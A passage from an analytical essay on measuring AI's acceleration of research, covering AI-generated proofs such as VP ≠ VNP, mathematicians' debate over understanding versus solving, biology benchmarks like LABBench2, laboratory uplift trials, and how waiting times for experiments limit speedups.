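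A failed audit would stop work on the contribution, and any release that depended on it, until the team could show that it understood what it had built. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's permission to release models and could force it to withdraw earlier releases. Bodkin and colleagues argue that ordinary approval is too weak a safeguard. In the open-source AI projects they studied, the amount of code had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. Anthropic reported that by August, AI was at least collaborating on more than 90% of its research and development, by the definitions in Epoch AI's scale. A person can approve work at any of those levels without understanding it.

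The audits have a practical advantage over the AECI, because a failed audit calls for a definite response and a rise in the AECI from 1.7 to 1.9 times its old rate does not. However, grading the audits would take experts and a lot of judgement, and the most productive teams might find them the most disruptive. The audits also would not directly limit the speed of progress. A company whose staff understood everything they built could pass every audit while its models improved at twice the old rate, leaving governments and the public with less time to respond.

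## Evidence from mathematics and the laboratory sciences

Comprehension audits treat human understanding as a safeguard, but many mathematicians consider it the whole purpose of research. In 2026, AI passed a very hard test by solving some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, yet mathematicians still disagree about how much this has advanced their field. Biologists and chemists disagree less about the goal of research, but their ideas have to hold up in experiments that can take weeks or years.

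### Two results from one day in November

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a matrix, a square table of numbers. If a matrix has two rows, (a, b) and (c, d), its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. Both formulas extend to larger matrices, with over six billion terms for a matrix with 13 rows. Shortcuts make the determinant easy to compute, but nobody had found a comparable one for the permanent. Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

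Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound for computing the permanent of an n × n matrix as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, where c is a positive constant. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Either bound is enough to settle the conjecture, but both are far below the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method takes, so the permanent's true difficulty is still unknown. If c were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, Anthropic's bound for a matrix with 1,024 rows would be about three million operations, whereas the best known method would take about 2^1024.

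People supplied the question and the earlier theory. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic said that an internal research model had discovered the result and that no human mathematician had checked the proof. The model wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and two independently written programs checked it. Such programs confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper says it means.

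In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) thinks the two companies' proofs work in similar ways and notes that neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme aimed directly at this question.

Also on November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total weight, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. The best earlier algorithm without random choices was slower by a factor of at most about four on any network a computer could store. The practical gain is small, but theorists had wanted such an algorithm for decades.

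Khanna and his two co-authors wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Anthropic published its proof without that human work. AI did not have to find a worthwhile question in either case, because specialists had long agreed that both problems mattered. The results are therefore excellent evidence that AI can solve hard problems, but they reveal little about its research judgement.

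### The Fields medallists' declaration

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories, including Tao, accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many fields, but objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark. They said solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding.

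Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because such a problem usually went unsolved until somebody had a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed the solution, simplified it and connected it with earlier work, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. People also learned from failed attempts. In Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, compares getting a solution without this process to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

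The medallists' concern was soon tested when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on October 6. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs were yet understood by any human. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI's help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and used a strange new construction where she suspected a more natural one might work.

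But Moshkovitz also asked Astra to state the properties of one part of the proof, and it did so by combining claims from throughout the paper. AI can therefore help people understand a proof as well as produce one. If it becomes good at explaining, the gap between solving a problem and understanding the solution might shrink.

Other mathematicians reject the declaration's ranking of the two goals. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum between mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand and those who want to understand in order to solve problems. Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, is reluctant to call either temperament wrong. He agrees that people learn from failed attempts, and recalls discovering a pattern in successive differences of powers while trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11.

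A proved theorem can also be useful to people who do not understand its proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. In his view, machine-checked proofs add to what mathematicians can build on. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the purpose of mathematics but notes that universities and journals have long rewarded the number of papers. He argues that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at what those institutions reward.

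The medallists have a strong case that a solved problem is no longer a reliable sign of human insight. Their claim that solutions matter only as a means to understanding is much weaker, because an engineer who needs to know whether a fast method exists benefits from a correct answer even if nobody can explain it.

### What a measure of faster mathematics would count

A count of theorems would be nearly useless, because a computer can prove endless true statements that nobody needs. A count of famous problems solved is much better, because mathematicians chose those problems before AI could solve them. By that measure, mathematics has accelerated enormously. But a proof that opens a new field counts the same as one that only confirms what everybody believed. For example, the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised Aaronson's confidence in the related conjecture P ≠ NP only from 95% to 96%.

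Standards also change as results become more common. Yupan Liu recently used AI to prove that quantum protocols with two messages are as powerful as those with three or more. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that this would have been one of the top complexity results of 2025, but he had to remind himself that it had happened. A committee that honoured the ten best results every year would not record any acceleration, because the number of awards is fixed.

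Evaluators could also count how often later proofs rely on a result, since a Lean proof identifies the theorems it depends on. This would give credit to Nguyen's useful but poorly understood theorems. AI systems could inflate the count by citing one another's minor results, so uses in physics or engineering would be more convincing. To measure understanding, evaluators could record how long it takes before specialists can explain a proof's main idea without AI, or before someone writes a version that graduate students can follow.

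The number of problems solved and the number of solutions people understand could grow at very different rates. Suppose mathematicians in some field used to solve ten major problems a year and came to understand all ten solutions. With AI, they get 100 solutions a year and come to understand 20. Problem-solving is then ten times as fast and understanding twice as fast, but each year adds 80 solutions that the mathematicians don't understand. The field will eventually slow down if further progress needs people who understand earlier results, but it may not if AI can build on those results itself.

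OpenAI's recent work gives some support to the second possibility. In October, the company proved that computers can multiply large n-by-n matrices in roughly n^(9/4) steps. Seven weeks later, it proved that no method can do fundamentally better. In another paper dated the same day, it improved on its October bound for the Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing, and proved that the new bound was essentially the best possible. Aaronson expects that people may need years to understand such solutions, so the company's models clearly produced the later proofs before people had understood the earlier ones. However, the later proofs may not depend on the earlier ones, and both sets concern questions that people had already asked.

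Even a good measure of mathematical progress would be a poor guide to progress in other fields. The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities* reports on the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, in which more than 150 professors objected to companies using specific mathematical tasks as evidence of general reasoning. That objection still holds, especially for sciences where no program can check the answer, although the professors' warning not to believe the hype about AI's mathematical ability now looks too sceptical.

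### From biology questions to laboratory plans

Early tests of AI in biology mostly had multiple-choice questions. LAB-Bench, published in 2024, went further than most, with questions about searching the literature, reading figures and correcting laboratory procedures, but models still chose from a list of answers. On several parts, models came close to a perfect score or outscored people. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes LAB-Bench's successor, which has 1,912 tasks closer to a biologist's daily work.

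| Kind of work | LAB-Bench | LABBench2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a figure | Choose an answer about an image | Write an answer using the image, the whole paper, or a paper the model must find |
| Working with DNA sequences | Use a sequence given in the question | Use a given sequence, open a file, or find the sequence |
| Correcting a procedure | Choose the right correction | Find the error in a longer procedure that would explain a failed result |
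| Copying DNA into another organism (cloning) | Choose an answer about one aspect of the work | Design every step and choose the materials, which software then checks by simulation |

A new set of 150 tasks tests judgement about evidence. The model has no checklist of what to look for and must work out why experts excluded certain studies from reviews of medical research.

Models' accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower on LABBench2 than on the corresponding parts of LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the kind of task. The same models took both tests, so their high scores on LAB-Bench depended a good deal on the form of the questions. They read figures well when they were given the image, less well when they had to find it in a paper, and worst when they had to find the paper too. They also did very poorly when they had to retrieve a DNA sequence themselves. Full cloning designs are the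 most realistic tasks, but there are only 14, so one extra success raises that score by about seven percentage points.

OpenAI's FrontierScience, which covers physics, chemistry and biology, showed a similar gap in December 2025. It has 100 short questions written by former science olympiad medallists and 60 research problems written by scientists with doctorates. An AI grader marks each research answer out of ten, and a score of at least seven counts as success. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research problems. Laurent and colleagues nevertheless group FrontierScience with tests that mostly measure knowledge, because it doesn't reproduce the sequence of steps in real research.

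All these scores come from models that are now about a year old, and newer ones probably do better. But even a perfect score on LABBench2 would not show that AI could run a biology project. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out physical laboratory work, unclear goals, and repeated attempts over days or weeks.

### Does AI help people in a laboratory?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied whether such knowledge helps a person do an experiment. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink argue in *Long-Form Tasks* that short questions are a poor test of this. A person doing a complex experiment needs a plan whose steps fit together, and a model can state the relevant facts without being able to write one. Experts also invent the questions, so a correct answer may not remove any obstacle that a real user faces. Combining scores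 from all of biology can hide a model's unusual strength in one area.

They recommend human uplift studies, in which one group works with AI and another with only the internet. Because these are slow and expensive, the institute developed a cheaper substitute that requires a model to write full instructions for a laboratory task. In one example, the model must explain how to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the modification spread through pollen. An AI grader awards up to ten points, and a score of five or more means the plan could work.

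The grader rated 86% of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, as workable. But when human experts re-marked a small sample of passing plans from various models, they lowered the scores of more than 70%. Often a plan described the DNA that would carry the new gene only in general terms, when the marking scheme required its name. Changing the scheme could resolve some of that disagreement. A more serious limit is that written plans involve no trial and error. The hardest part of real laboratory work may be finding out why an experiment failed, and the institute does not know whether its written tasks predict success in the laboratory.

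A randomised trial in mid-2025 supports that caution. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of virology tasks. Of those who could use AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

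The trial is good evidence that the AI of the time did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a substantial benefit on individual steps, and too few people finished for the main comparison to reveal much about smaller gains. It is weak evidence about professional scientists, who can recognise bad advice and already know how to handle the equipment. They might gain more from AI because they can use its suggestions, or less because they need fewer of them.

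### More papers on fewer topics

Studies of professional scientists mostly count papers. Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. But AI adoption was associated with a fall of almost 5% in the range of topics scientists collectively studied.

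These figures do not show that AI tripled anyone's output. Ambitious scientists in well-funded fields may be more likely to adopt AI and would have published more without it. The data also go back decades, so much of the AI is older machine learning rather than language models. But the contrast between individual and collective results is important because, if AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data, each can publish more while scientists collectively explore less.

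*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) found that researchers who appeared to have started writing with language models went on to post between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Complex writing had previously been a sign of a better paper, but among papers written with AI it was a sign of a worse one. Reviewers could therefore no longer use polished writing as a rough guide to quality. Some of the extra papers may add little, much as programmers wrote far more code without releasing correspondingly more software.

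The study that seemed to measure discoveries most directly should not count as evidence. In 2024, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that AI had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials, but the university announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

### Waiting for cells and patients

Suppose one round of a biology experiment takes ten days, seven of them spent waiting for cells to grow. Faster thinking can't shorten that wait, so if AI did everything else instantly, the round would still take seven days and, by Amdahl's law, the work would go only 1.4 times as fast. AI could save more time by making each round more informative. If better choices also cut the number of rounds from ten to five, the project would take 35 days instead of 100.

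In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced work in which GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory and used the results to plan the next ones. Over six rounds, it tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells and reduced the cost of production by about 40%. The laboratory could test thousands of mixtures at once, but GPT-5 could not use the results of a round until it finished. The method also needs robots, suitable chemicals and a result that machines can measure, which many experiments lack.

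Clinical trials are slower still. If a drug takes four years to find and eight years to test in people, making the first stage ten times as fast reduces the total from 12 years to 8.4. AI could have a larger effect by choosing better drugs, since only about one in ten that enter trials is approved. Doubling that proportion would yield twice as many approved drugs from the same number of trials, although each would take just as long. Doctors can sometimes save time by measuring an early sign, such as blood pressure, instead of waiting to see who has a stroke. But the early sign is itself a proxy, and a drug can improve it without helping patients.

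Part of AI research resembles mathematics, because a program can quickly confirm that code runs faster and still gives the right output. But most claims about how a model will behave have to be tested by experiment, as in biology, and somebody has to decide whether the result is real and worth pursuing.

AI researchers can shorten the wait for experimental results more easily than medical researchers can. An AI company can buy more computers, and it can often test an idea on a small model before trying it on a large one, although some methods work only at scale. A medical researcher can test a drug on mice, but mice are often a poor guide to its effects in people. And finding out whether a drug prevents strokes over five years takes at least five years, however much money is available.
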